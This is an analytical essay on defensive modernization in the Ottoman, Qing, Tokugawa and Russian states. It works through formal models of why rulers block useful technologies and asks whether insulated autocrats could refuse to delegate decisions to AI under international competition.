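# Defensive modernization after military defeat, and whether autocracies can refuse to delegate to AI

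## Defensive modernization and the question about AI

Defensive modernization is reform that a ruler undertakes mainly to avoid defeat or domination by a stronger foreign power. Often the ruler has already spent years rejecting the same technology or institution. In 1877 China's Qing government bought the country's first commercial railway and dismantled it. The dynasty later lost a war to Japan, and by 1911 it was staking its survival on railways.

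Reversals like this one bear on whether autocrats can refuse to delegate decisions to AI. Some researchers expect competition between countries to push governments to delegate more and more of them. A ruler who answers to no voters seems able to refuse. Several such rulers refused railways, printing presses or new kinds of army, and their governments later changed course. How long they held out, and what ended the refusal, is at least some evidence about how long a modern autocrat could refuse AI.

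### The term and its uses

The origin of the phrase "defensive modernization" is uncertain, and historians have applied it to rather different places. The German historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler put it in the subtitle of the first volume of his history of German society (1987). He used it for the reforms that Prussia and the Confederation of the Rhine, a league of German states under Napoleon's protection, carried out while France dominated Germany.

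Other historians use it mainly for countries outside western Europe. Curtin (2000), in *The World and the West*, wrote a chapter on the "varieties" of defensive modernization, then gave Meiji Japan and the Ottoman Empire a chapter each. He filed all three under the heading "Conversion", next to a chapter on Christian missions in East Africa, which suggests that he saw such reform as one of the ways people took up European practices without a conqueror imposing them. In *Editors Introduction Reflections on Japanese and Turkish Modernization and Global History*, the editors look back at a 1964 volume by Robert Ward and Dankwart Rustow. As they summarize it, Japan and Turkey both managed a successful defensive modernization against the prospect of colonization, with a pragmatic political elite and a strong army in the lead. Japan stood at one end of the spectrum and Turkey somewhere in the middle,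 still ahead of the rest of the Middle East. (The phrase may be the editors' own and not Ward and Rustow's.)

Historians of the Middle East also use a near-synonym, "defensive developmentalism". La Civiltà Cattolica's *La modernizzazione difensiva in Medio Oriente* credits the term to some British and American historians, who apply it to the region's nineteenth-century reforms. Besides weapons, the essay counts among those reforms economies that paid closer attention to the world market and the idea of a nation-state in place of the *umma*, the community of all Muslim believers. So the term can mean anything from buying better guns, which a government might do in a year or two, to changing what a state is, which it might resist for a century.

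The word "defensive" also implies a motive that not everyone accepts. Fedyukin (2016), in *'Westernizations' from Peter I to Meiji*, describes the traditional view that rulers outside western Europe reformed because better-armed European powers threatened them. Fedyukin points out that this view doesn't explain why some states failed to reform under real threat while others reformed quickly under a slight one. It also leaves unexplained why rulers would reform when doing so endangered the soldiers they already depended on, such as the *strel'tsy* (the musketeers of Muscovy), the Ottoman Janissaries and the samurai.

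Fedyukin's alternative explanation starts from political survival at home. A ruler whose domestic position is stable tends to leave things as they are, even with a foreign enemy near. Reform comes when the domestic balance breaks down and challengers appear, who take up Westernization to gain supporters and weaken their rivals. In his reading, the factional fighting around these reforms comes first and makes them possible by producing a new ruling coalition, rather than being a conservative backlash against them.

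If Fedyukin is right, foreign threat alone is a poor predictor of reform, and some textbook cases of defensive modernization may not have been defensive. He need not be right about every case. A lost war can also wreck a ruler's position at home, so the two explanations will often fit the same events. They differ when a ruler is secure at home but threatened from abroad, because the traditional view predicts reform and Fedyukin's predicts none.

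### Defeat, threat and other people's defeats

Accounts of these reforms tend to attribute them to "defeat" without distinguishing between losing a war, facing a foreign power strong enough to win one, and watching another country lose.

Japan went through all three within about twenty-five years. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) compares Japan's modernization with China's and lets a reader distinguish the episodes. Japanese leaders first took the danger seriously when Britain beat China in the First Opium War, which ended in 1842. They tried to avoid conflict with the Western powers, while disagreement among the regional lords and a shortage of money delayed defence reforms. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with an American squadron and threatened Japan, but there was no battle. Fighting came in 1863 and 1864, when Western warships bombarded Kagoshima, in the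 domain of Satsuma, and Western forces fought the domain of Chōshū at Shimonoseki. The central government had already begun its military reforms in 1862, so defeat in battle cannot have started the process.

The distinction changes the lag, which is the number of years between a first serious defeat or threat and the reform in question. A figure for how long rulers hold out therefore means very little without its starting point. For the conscript army that replaced the samurai in 1873, the lag is 31 years counting from China's defeat, 20 from Perry's arrival, and 10 from the bombardment of Kagoshima. Haym and Motin expect adaptation in China and Japan only after about 1860, by which time, they argue, East Asian governments should have understood that they now belonged to the same system of competing states as Europe. Counting from then gives a lag of about 13 years.

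Losing a war also doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from it. Haym and Motin describe a dominant conservative view in China in the 1860s, after two defeats by European powers, that the country had lost through its own restraint and could beat the Europeans if it really wanted to. Another country's defeat is presumably even easier to explain away, but a state that learns from it keeps its own army and treasury. The broader term *external threat* covers the chance that a foreign power invades or coerces the state, whether or not that power has already won a war.

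### The claim about AI and the state

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI system plotting to seize power. On this account, governments have always needed people to pay taxes, work, staff offices and fight, which has given people some hold over governments even where nobody votes. Autocracies are at most a partial exception, since even a totalitarian state needs people to run its security apparatus, and the possibility of a coup or an uprising restrains it somewhat. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. If AI systems did the taxable work and the policing, people's hold over governments would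 weaken much further.

Kulveit and colleagues give geopolitical competition as one reason governments would go along with this. Countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation might be at a significant disadvantage against countries "willing to give more power to AI systems". They think the pressure is especially strong in military applications, economic planning and diplomatic strategy, where moving first may bring an advantage. They also predict more generally that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose out to those who give in.

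This argument is familiar in international relations. Neorealism, the theory that states must rely on their own power because no authority stands above them, predicts that governments will copy whatever practices make their rivals strong, much as firms copy a more efficient competitor. Haym and Motin work within that theory and try to explain why the copying often goes badly, and why some states with every means to imitate barely react for decades. They argue that long dominance fixes old practices in the minds of leaders and officials, so formerly strong states are slow to change and formerly weak ones are quick. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore be real and still take a very long time to change what states do.

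A more direct objection is that an *insulated* ruler can refuse to delegate to AI. Such a ruler faces little pressure from elections, courts or market competition, though perhaps much from rivals at home and armies abroad. A company that insists on slow human managers may lose its customers to one that does not, and an elected government that falls behind may lose office. But if an insulated ruler keeps AI out of the ministries and the general staff, neither voters nor competing firms can punish him. He may also have a strong motive to refuse because of the political replacement effect, which is economists' term for the loss a ruler expects when a useful innovation makes him easier to remove from power. On this view, autocracies might be the places where humans go on making the decisions, although those humans would be a small group and the rest of the population would gain little from it.

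Insulation can also favour adoption. Kulveit and colleagues list greater control among the incentives for governments to adopt AI. Human officials build power bases of their own, take bribes and sometimes disobey on grounds of conscience. AI systems do none of this if the government can control them. A ruler who fears his generals may find that attractive, and no court or parliament will stop him. The objection therefore requires both the absence of voters and rulers who fear losing control to AI systems, or to whoever operates them, more than they fear the people those systems would replace.

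### From adoption to delegation

The historical cases are offered as a reply to the claim that insulated rulers can refuse to delegate to AI. Sultans, shoguns, emperors and tsars were also insulated from voters and competitors, and several of them banned useful technologies, restricted them or declined to pay for them. But they were still exposed to foreign armies. On this reading, a stronger power eventually punished the refusal, and the state then either adopted what its rulers had refused or suffered for the lack of it. An autocrat who refuses AI today should expect the same from rivals who accept it.

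Fedyukin's argument complicates this reply but does not refute it. If challengers carry out the reforms, refusal may last until a new ruler takes power. Whether the old ruler starts delegating or is replaced by someone who does may not matter much for whether humans keep control of government decisions. It matters a good deal for how long refusal can last, because a secure ruler might hold out for a lifetime. Refusal could also last as long as peace does if rulers learn only from their own defeats, but if they learn from other countries' defeats, one war in which AI plainly decided the outcome might change many governments' minds at once.

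A larger difficulty is that Kulveit and colleagues are worried about delegation, while the record of rulers who gave in and bought railways and rifles is, on its face, a record of adoption. *Adoption* means acquiring and using a technology while people still make the decisions about its use. *Delegation* means letting another agent, human or machine, make decisions that the ruler or the ruler's officials made before. A government that builds a railway has adopted a technology, because its officers still decide which troops board the train and where they get off.

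The reply therefore needs a separate argument that adopting AI leads to delegating decisions to it. One could argue that the two are hard to separate. If the advantage lies in making decisions faster than an enemy can, a general staff that insists on reviewing each decision loses most of the benefit. However, a good part of the advantage might come from uses that leave people in charge, such as sorting intelligence or planning supplies, and a cautious ruler could adopt only those.

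The nineteenth-century reforms involved some delegation to human officials. Haym and Motin report that Perry's arrival sped up a move in Japan towards choosing officials on merit, and that soon after 1900 senior civil servants, most of them graduates of Tokyo Imperial University, had a large share in making policy. A government could dismiss or arrest these men, and they had families, careers and a country to lose. The reforms don't show whether rulers who delegated to such officials under foreign pressure would also delegate to AI.

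### The four states

None of the four governments answered to an elected national parliament when its troubles began, and all faced foreign powers with better armies or navies.

The Ottoman sultan ruled from Constantinople and shared power with the Janissaries, a standing infantry strong enough to depose him. Russia and Austria pressed on the empire's European frontiers and defeated it in the war that ended in 1792.

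The Qing, a Manchu dynasty, ruled China through a centralized civil service and provincial governors appointed by the court. Britain and France pressed China from the sea and from their colonies to the south, Russia from the north, and later Japan from the east.

The Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, presided over some 260 domains in Japan, each with its own administration and soldiers. The United States forced the country open to foreigners in the 1850s, and Britain, France and the Netherlands joined it in using force there in the 1860s. In 1868 a group consisting mostly of samurai from the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū took power from the shoguns in the emperor's name.

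A tsar ruled Russia without an elected parliament until 1906. Britain and France, allied with the Ottomans, defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–1856, and Japan defeated it in 1905. But for much of the nineteenth century, Russia was also one of the powers threatening the other three.

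## Formal models of when a ruler blocks a technology

A ruler *blocks* a technology when he chooses to ban, restrict or refuse to fund it even though it would raise output. This is puzzling because he can tax whatever his country produces, so he should normally welcome anything that makes it produce more. Two formal models offer explanations. In one, the ruler fears that he will lose power if the technology is adopted. In the other, he stays in power but finds taxes harder to collect.

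The models must also specify how a foreign threat affects the ruler's decision, which historical narratives rarely do. Somewhat surprisingly, in these models no threat is severe enough to change some rulers' decisions.

### The political replacement effect

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that an innovation can make a ruler both richer and easier to remove. They call this the political replacement effect, after Kenneth Arrow's result that a monopolist gains less from a new product than an outsider would, because the product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. A ruler who innovates likewise risks losing the position he already holds.

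An older explanation is that vested interests, groups whose income would fall, block new technology. Acemoglu and Robinson think that power matters more than income, because a group that kept its power could tax the winners to recover its losses. British landowners kept political power for most of the nineteenth century and mostly did not resist industry, even though it reduced land values. The same reasoning explains why citizens can't pay the ruler to step aside, since he couldn't make them keep their promise once he had lost power.

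A useful technology could make a ruler easier to remove in three ways. It might enrich a rival group, such as factory owners, who then spend the money on a contest for power. It might also leave him less sure where revolts will start. Suppose he has 100 battalions and ten regions, and puts 50 battalions in each of the two dangerous ones. If industrialization shifts the discontent and he no longer knows which two to watch, he has to put ten in each region, so a revolt meets ten battalions instead of 50 and has a better chance. Finally, a ruler who has survived for years is probably well suited to existing conditions and loses that advantage when they change. Acemoglu and Robinson don't choose among these explanations. They assume that a ruler tends to become easier to remove after he innovates.

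### The condition for adopting

In the model a country produces output A, and the new technology raises this to αA, where α is greater than 1. A 10 per cent gain means α = 1.1. Adoption costs nothing. Each period runs in this order:

1. The ruler adopts the technology or blocks it.
2. Chance determines how costly it would be to remove him.
3. The citizens observe that cost and decide whether to replace him.
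4. If they do, the new ruler makes his own decision about the technology. He always adopts it.
5. Whoever is now in power collects taxes in proportion to output.

"Citizens" is a loose word here, since Acemoglu and Robinson expect similar results if revolutions or coups do the removing.

If the ruler has adopted the technology, the cost of removing him, as a share of output, is equally likely to fall anywhere from μ−½ to μ+½, where μ is the incumbent's advantage. If he has blocked it, the range is γμ−½ to γμ+½. The number γ is at least 1 and measures how much adoption erodes his advantage. At γ = 1 adoption erodes nothing, and at γ = 2 it halves his average advantage.

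If a ruler adopts the technology, citizens remove him only if the cost of doing so is below zero, which can happen if he is so incompetent that the country gains by losing him. He therefore survives with probability ½+μ. If he blocks it, citizens are more willing to remove him, because his successor will adopt the technology, which brings a gain of α−1. He then survives only if the cost of removal is at least α−1, which has probability ½+γμ−(α−1). So blocking preserves the ruler's advantage but also gives citizens a reason to remove him.

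These sums can stray below 0 or above 1, so the model uses P[x], which is x held between 0 and 1. The ruler cares about his income for as long as he stays in power, and he adopts if

αP[½+μ] ≥ P[½+γμ−(α−1)].

The left side is the ruler's chance of surviving if he adopts the technology, scaled up because adoption makes the country he taxes richer. The right side is his chance of surviving if he blocks it.

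If α = 1.1, μ = 0.2 and γ = 2.2, adopting gives the ruler a 70 per cent chance of survival and, with the extra output, an expected payoff of 0.77. Blocking gives him an 84 per cent chance and a payoff of 0.84, so he blocks, giving up about a tenth of his income to raise his chance of survival by 14 percentage points. With the same α and μ, he would adopt at any γ up to 1.85. A smaller gain in output makes blocking more likely, and when the gain is close to zero, almost any erosion of his advantage is enough to make him block.

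In this model, a planner who cared only about the country's output would always adopt the technology, so blocking it is a loss to everyone except the ruler.

### Secure rulers, insecure rulers and those in between

In the model, greater security makes a ruler more willing to innovate over some ranges and less willing over others. The table varies only the incumbent's advantage, holding α at 1.1 and γ at 2.2.

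| Incumbent's advantage μ | Chance of survival if he adopts | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 0.605 | 0.51 | adopts |
| 0.20 | 70% | 0.77 | 0.84 | blocks |
| 0.30 | 80% | 0.88 | 1.00 | blocks |
| 0.45 | 95% | 1.045 | 1.00 | adopts |

The weakest ruler has hardly any advantage for the technology to erode, and refusing it would give people another reason to replace him, so adopting it makes him safer. The strongest ruler is nearly certain to survive either way, so he adopts it for the money. Rulers with a μ between about 0.14 and 0.41 do better by blocking it, because they have an advantage worth protecting and a real chance of losing it.

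The upper limit holds for any value of γ. The right side of the condition is a probability and can't exceed 1, so a ruler never blocks once α(½+μ) reaches 1. With α = 1.1, this happens when μ is about 0.41. Acemoglu and Robinson say a ruler never blocks when μ is at least ½, where a ruler who adopts cannot lose office, but their formula rules out blocking at somewhat lower values of μ too.

This matters for rulers insulated from voters and markets, because μ covers coups and palace plots as well as elections. A sultan who never faces an election but whose guards can depose him may be in the range where blocking is in his interest, so we can't predict from insulation alone whether a ruler will block.

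Acemoglu and Robinson place Britain, and Germany from the 1850s, at the secure end of the scale, the nineteenth-century United States at the competitive end, and Russia and Austria-Hungary in between. They call their historical readings speculative and say that these need statistical testing. That seems right, since they had no measure of μ or γ independent of the outcome. For example, Ottoman and Chinese rulers look highly entrenched because they sat at the top of steep hierarchies, so the model implies that they would adopt new technologies, yet they often blocked them. In the longer 2002 working paper, Acemoglu and Robinson reply that γ was probably high in these countries and that their rulers were less secure than they looked. Both claims are plausible, but by adjusting two quantities after the fact, one could fit the model to almost any ruler's choice.

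An extended version adds income that doesn't grow with technology, such as the rents of an estate worked by serfs. This makes a ruler more cautious, because he loses the rents if he loses power, and adopting doesn't increase them. Suppose γ is 1.7 and the other numbers are as before. A ruler who lived on taxes alone would adopt, since 0.77 is more than 0.74. If he also has rents, and values next period's income at 90 per cent of this period's, he adopts only once his tax revenue is about 1.1 times his rents. An educated workforce makes him more willing to adopt, because it raises taxable output.

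In this version, blocking can end without any foreign enemy. Incumbents fall from time to time, each new ruler adopts a technology on taking power, and output slowly rises until taxes outweigh rents even for an incumbent. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that this may take a very long time. In the earlier example, where a blocking ruler had an 84 per cent chance of surviving each period, he would last a little over six periods on average. A period has no fixed length, so this figure can't be converted into a lag in years.

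### Adding a foreign enemy

To include an external threat, Acemoglu and Robinson suppose that the ruler learns of a single possible invasion that he had not expected. If it succeeds, he loses everything. Success depends on luck and on the two countries' output. The symbol φ stands for how dangerous the enemy is and δ for how advanced its technology is compared with the ruler's own, and only their product φδ matters. The ruler escapes invasion with probability P[α/φδ] if he adopts and P[1/φδ] if he blocks. He now adopts if

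αP[½+μ] × P[α/φδ] ≥ P[½+γμ−(α−1)] × P[1/φδ].

When φδ is 1 or less, no invasion can succeed and the condition is the same as before. The ruler with γ = 2.2 blocked in peacetime. If φδ is 1.25, he has an 88 per cent chance of escaping invasion if he adopts and an 80 per cent chance if he blocks. Adopting is now worth 0.77 × 0.88, or 0.678, and blocking is worth 0.84 × 0.80, or 0.672, so he narrowly prefers to adopt. He would already have switched at a φδ of about 1.09, when blocking carried only an 8 per cent risk of conquest.

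Now raise γ to 2.4. Blocking is worth 0.88 in peacetime and 0.704 when φδ is 1.25, so this ruler still blocks. A more frightening enemy doesn't change his mind. Once φδ exceeds α, both chances of escape are below 1 and both shrink in proportion as the threat grows. The threat cancels out, and for a ruler who could lose power at home after adopting, the condition becomes

α²(½+μ) ≥ P[½+γμ−(α−1)].

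With these numbers the left side is 0.847 and the right side is 0.88, so he blocks however severe the threat. At φδ = 5, for example, his chance of escaping invasion is 22 per cent if he adopts and 20 per cent if he blocks. The enemy will probably conquer him either way, and the two percentage points he would gain by adopting are too few to justify the extra danger at home.

Acemoglu and Robinson don't state this result, although it follows from their condition. They propose that elites are less likely to block when the threat is severe and the enemy more developed, and add that an increase in either will "typically" make blocking less likely. That is correct until φδ reaches α, after which further increases have no effect. In a working-paper footnote, they argue that a growing threat continues to favour adoption, but their calculation appears to use 1−α/φδ by mistake, where the condition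 in the main text has α/φδ.

With α = 1.1 and μ = 0.2, a threat changes the ruler's decision only when γ lies between 1.85 and about 2.24. Below that range he adopts the technology even without a threat, and above it he never adopts it. If γ is held at 2.2 and μ varies, a severe threat narrows the range of μ in which rulers block from 0.14–0.41 to roughly 0.21–0.33, so the rulers who still block are again those who are moderately secure.

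However, this result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a country's fighting strength is just its output, so a technology that raises output by 10 per cent makes the country only 10 per cent stronger. If the same technology raised fighting strength by more than about 14 per cent, the ruler with γ = 2.4 would give in to a severe threat. A better rifle or a railway to the frontier might well do that, but a printing press probably would not. It seems safer, then, to conclude from the model that foreign threats should fairly easily make a reluctant ruler accept weapons, but may fail to make him accept technologies whose military value is small or slow to appear.

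Later work extends the idea beyond a single enemy. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) argues that the structure of the international system affects how much states compete, and therefore how willing leaders are to let in foreign technology.

### Legitimacy and tax revenue

Ottoman sultans restricted printing in Arabic script for more than two centuries. *The political economy of mass printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) attributes this to the fear that printed books would weaken the religious authorities, whom the sultan relied on to persuade people that his rule, and therefore his taxes, were rightful. In the paper's model, the ruler cannot lose power and wants as much tax revenue as he can get.

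The country produces a taxable surplus S₀. Evasion, corruption and the cost of enforcement eat up part of what the ruler demands, and β₀ is the share of the surplus that actually reaches him. People resist less when they think a ruler legitimate, so legitimacy raises that share. A new technology then appears, and θ measures how far the ruler lets people use it. At θ = 1 nobody uses it, and at θ* they put it to its most productive use. The surplus grows to S₀θ, while the ruler's share becomes β₀e^(λθ). The number λ measures what the technology does to his legitimacy. (Coşgel and colleagues call it γ, but it has nothing to do with Acemoglu and Robinson's γ.) His revenue is the product of the two:

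β₀S₀θe^(λθ).

If λ is positive, revenue rises with every additional use and the ruler allows them all. Coşgel and colleagues put firearms in this category because better-armed soldiers were also more effective at collecting taxes. If λ is negative, each further use enlarges the surplus but shrinks the ruler's share of it, and revenue peaks at θ = −1/λ. If this peak lies beyond θ*, the ruler allows free use. If it lies below 1, he bans the technology. If it lies between 1 and θ*, he permits uses up to the peak and forbids the rest.

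The table shows his revenue, in multiples of β₀S₀, when θ* = 3.

| Effect on legitimacy λ | No use (θ = 1) | Some use (θ = 2) | Full use (θ = 3) | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.82 | 1.34 | 1.65 | free use |
| −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.67 | restriction at θ = 2 |
| −1.2 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | ban |

Only comparisons within a row mean anything, because the formula subtracts legitimacy even at θ = 1, when nobody is using the technology.

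In the middle row, the ruler does better with full use than with a ban, and only slightly better still with the partial restriction. Policing a restriction also costs money, which Coşgel and colleagues add to the model as a separate term. If free use needs no policing, the partial restriction stops being worthwhile once policing costs more than about 0.07β₀S₀, and the ban in the bottom row stops being worthwhile above about 0.22β₀S₀.

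Whether a ruler blocks a technology depends partly on how easy it is to monitor. Coşgel and colleagues note that a ban on printing in one script was easier to enforce than a list of forbidden titles. Suppression was harder in western Europe, where a printer could find an alternative in a competing state.

However, a ruler with little capacity to tax may adopt more technology. In *Technology adoption in autocratic economies*, Janus (2023) models an autocrat whom taxpayers can oust, and technology makes this easier. A ruler who taxes people less may adopt more, presumably because they have less reason to remove him. Consistent with this, Janus finds that autocracies that collect more tax tend to have lower productivity.

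### What ends a restriction

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model an outside threat can end blocking, while in Coşgel and colleagues' model blocking ends when the ruler finds someone else to legitimize him. As Ottoman sultans came to depend on provincial notables, printing threatened the sultans less. The notables didn't need to want the printing press, but they had nothing to lose from it because their standing didn't rest on controlling how people learned. In the formula, λ moves towards zero, and a ban gives way to a restriction and eventually to free use.

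The two explanations also differ in how long the change should last. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler who adopts a technology only because of a threat goes back to blocking the next one once the threat has passed, since his position at home is the same as before. A change that comes from a new source of legitimacy should last longer.

A companion model in *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) allows for both. The ruler draws legitimacy from two groups. Let a and b be how heavily he relies on each, and g and h how much the technology helps or harms each group's ability to support him. He adopts the technology if ag + bh is above some negative cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is −0.3, and the technology seriously harms the clergy (g = −0.8) but doesn't affect the other group (h = 0). If the ruler relies mostly on the clergy (a = 0.6), the sum is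 −0.48 and he blocks the technology. If his reliance on the clergy falls to 0.3, the sum is −0.24 and he adopts it.

Foreign danger affects the cut-off because the more a technology improves a ruler's odds against an invader, the more legitimacy he will sacrifice to have it. In principle, then, a foreign threat and a new set of allies can each make him more willing to allow the technology.

Coşgel and colleagues nevertheless argue that defeat alone doesn't explain the timing. The first licence to print in Ottoman Turkish came more than forty years after the failed Ottoman siege of Vienna in 1683, and they date Russia's turn to pro-industrial policy to the 1880s, decades after the Crimean War. Such delays are hard to explain with a model in which the ruler responds within a single period, but they don't show that defeat was unimportant. In the same paper's account of Russia, the lost war set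 off reforms that gradually ended landowners' control of the bureaucracy, which removed much of the resistance to industry. On this account, the new source of legitimacy was itself a slow result of the defeat.

Defeat may also affect the ruler's choice by making him less secure at home. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that losing the Crimean War probably increased the political danger to the monarchy, which in their terms means a lower μ. If a lost war cuts μ from 0.2 to 0.1 for the ruler with γ = 2.4, whom no foreign threat could persuade to adopt, adopting is worth 0.66 and blocking 0.64, so he adopts even without a foreign threat. But the same kind of shock can make a more secure ruler block. With γ = 2.2, a ruler who would have adopted at μ = 0.45 blocks if μ falls to 0.3. Fedyukin's claim that reform follows trouble at home therefore fits the model only for rulers who were not very secure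 to begin with.

### What both models leave out

The most obvious omission from these models is that rulers make mistakes. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the ruler knows how dangerous his enemy is. If the ruler with γ = 2.2 believes that φδ is 1.05 when it is really 1.25, he compares 0.77 with 0.80 and blocks, although he would adopt if he knew the true value. The Chinese conservatives whom Haym and Motin describe, who blamed their country's defeats on its own restraint, made roughly this error. Coşgel and colleagues say in the companion paper that their results survive if a cautious ruler is unsure how strongly a technology affects his legitimacy, as long as he knows whether it helps or hurts. This covers a ruler who is unsure about the size of an effect, but not one who is confident and wrong.

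Neither model includes the cost of acquiring the technology. Coşgel and colleagues include the cost of suppressing it, but railways and modern armies are also expensive to obtain. In the example with φδ = 1.25, adopting beat blocking by so little that an acquisition cost of 1 per cent of what the ruler expects from adopting would make him block again. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a technology protects the country in the same period in which the ruler adopts it, but a real army takes years to retrain. If the enemy arrives first, the ruler has taken the risk at home and got no protection for it, so a very near threat might give him less reason to adopt than a somewhat distant one.

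The models also mostly leave out factions. Acemoglu and Robinson's working paper ends by calling for a theory of how coalitions form, because the German elite's security, and partly the British elite's, came from alliances they had made. Coşgel and colleagues treat clergy, soldiers and notables as suppliers of legitimacy who cannot bargain with the ruler, or depose him to stop a reform, as the Janissaries could. A ruler who privately wants a technology may still refuse it because his guards would kill him for adopting it, and to outsiders this looks the same as if he opposed the technology himself.

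In both models, people still make every decision after the technology arrives. The ruler stays or another person replaces him, and whoever rules has more output to tax. To cover a technology that could make some of the ruler's decisions, as an AI system might, the formulas would need another term for what he loses by handing over those decisions while still in power.

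## The Ottoman record: printing, the Janissaries and the new army

There is little evidence that any Ottoman sultan banned the printing press, or that military defeat had much to do with the decision to license one. The late arrival of Turkish printing is still probably the best-known supposed case of a ruler blocking a useful technology, and Coşgel and colleagues designed their model of legitimacy to explain it. Military reform is a better case for the influence of defeat. Resistance to it was real and often violent, but came more from the sultan's own soldiers than from the sultan.

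### The missing ban

In the familiar account, Sultan Bayezid II made printing in Arabic script, which Turkish then used, punishable by death in 1485. His son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and it lasted until 1727, when Ahmed III licensed İbrahim Müteferrika, a Transylvanian convert to Islam, to open a press in Istanbul. Müteferrika's first book appeared in 1729, almost 280 years after Gutenberg began printing.

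Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, searched for the bans and concluded that they were a rumour that began in Europe. Blair (2023) describes that search in *Contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*. Schwartz found only two sultans' decrees about printing, from 1588 and 1727, and neither prohibited it. The rumour goes back to André Thevet, a French priest who had travelled in the Near East but knew no Arabic. In 1584 he dated the first ban to 1483, not 1485, and gave no evidence. Later historians repeated the claim, and some nineteenth-century Ottoman writers used the history of printing to argue that religion should have less influence.

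The absence of the decrees from the archives does not prove that they were never issued. Coşgel and colleagues report the objection that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so a decree of 1485 would be missing even if Bayezid had issued it. People's actions during his reign are better evidence. Leber notes in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* that Bayezid received a printed geography book as a gift from Florence in 1483. Ten years later two Jewish brothers from Spain, David and Samuel ibn Nachmias, opened a Hebrew press in his capital and ended their first book with a blessing on him. They would probably not have drawn the sultan's attention to their printing if it were punishable by death.

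A narrower restriction, on Jewish printers using Arabic type, is harder to rule out. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, also finds no archival trace of a ban but collects reports of this restriction. Two come from the travellers Pierre Belon, in the 1540s, and Kryštof Harant, in the 1590s. Leber distrusts both accounts because the travellers also said that the same printers published in Latin and Greek, and there is no evidence that Jewish presses of that century used anything but Hebrew letters. Harant may also have copied Belon.

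The third report is more persuasive. In 1634 Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector who hoped to revive Hebrew printing in Istanbul, planned a book in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin. He wrote that he would have to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters, because nobody there printed in Arabic type and "the Turks do not want it". This sounds more like disapproval than law. Coşgel and colleagues also see the promise in the 1727 licence that printing "will not again be hidden" as a sign that a serious restriction was ending, but it could equally be court rhetoric. Christians in Aleppo had begun printing religious books in Arabic type in 1706, two decades before the licence. There may well have been an unwritten rule, but if so the authorities applied it unevenly.

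### What the government permitted

Non-Muslims in the empire printed many books. Jewish presses published more than 460 titles in the sixteenth century, 280 of them in Istanbul, by Leber's count. Armenians opened a press in Istanbul in 1567 and Greeks in 1627. The authorities sometimes intervened over what a press printed. As Sabev recounts, Janissaries destroyed the Greek press in 1628, after Jesuit missionaries misled the court into thinking the press was hostile to Islam. In 1701 officials closed an Armenian press for spreading Catholic propaganda. They left other Armenian presses alone, on the grounds that Armenians had been printing books since ancient times.

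The decree of 1588 protected the book trade. Two Italian merchants, the Bandini brothers, were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, and people had been forcing open their shipments and taking the goods for little or no money. Sultan Murad III ordered his officials to stop this and to make sure buyers paid the correct price. Sabev describes local Muslims taking the books in anger, but the translation Leber quotes reads more like a complaint about robbery. The Medici press in Rome printed the decree at the back of its Arabic edition of Euclid, presumably to help sales, but an eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 1,967 unsold copies.

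Ahmed III's licence allowed Müteferrika to print dictionaries and books on history, medicine, astronomy, geography, travel and logic. It excluded religious law, commentary on the Qur'an, the traditions of the Prophet, and theology. The grand mufti, the empire's highest religious official, set the same limits in a legal opinion. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) reports that this opinion appointed three judges to check the books for mistakes and a sheikh to oversee the proofreading.

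Müteferrika printed the decree in his first book, with endorsements from sixteen leading religious scholars. Dipratu (2024), in *Blessings of the Printed Work*, finds that most offer only general praise, though two mention that printing saves the labour of copying. Dipratu adds that Müteferrika would probably not have collected so many endorsements if all scholars had already approved of printing.

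The press produced very little. Between 1729 and 1742 it printed 17 works in 12,500 copies, according to İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*, or 16 books in about 10,000 copies, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. By Ayalon's count, Turkish printers in Istanbul had produced a total of 24 books in roughly 13,000 copies by 1800. European printers had produced some 30,000 titles in fifteen to twenty million copies by 1500.

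### Defeat, copyists, scholars and readers

The Ottomans made peace with Austria at Passarowitz nine years before the licence, after a war in which they lost Belgrade. In 1732 Müteferrika printed his own treatise, which, according to TÜBA's *Usûlü’l-hikem fî Nizâmi’l-ümem*, proposed remedies for the basic problems of the Ottoman military. So the defeat may have helped him get his licence.

The mood at court doesn't fit this very well, though. Dipratu describes a relatively quiet period in which peace with the European powers left the court free for palaces, poetry and tulips. Sabev (2019), in *Formation of Ottoman Print Culture (1726-1746)*, writes that the fragrance of tulip gardens replaced the smell of gunpowder. A government that wanted printing for its army would probably not have left military subjects off the list or begun with a dictionary. It seems more likely that peace helped the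 press by giving the court time for it.

The connection with defeat is much clearer at the end of the century, when military reform created demand for printed books. In the 1780s Raşid Efendi, a government scribe, revived the press and lost money on two chronicles and a grammar. He and his partner agreed to print three more books only if the state paid for them, and all three were about military technology. In 1797 the government set up a new press in its school of military engineering because, as Başaran explains, it urgently needed textbooks. Princeton University Library (2009) counts at least 22 titles from the presses of 1797 and 1803 in their first ten years, compared with 24 from Müteferrika's press and its successors in 65 years.

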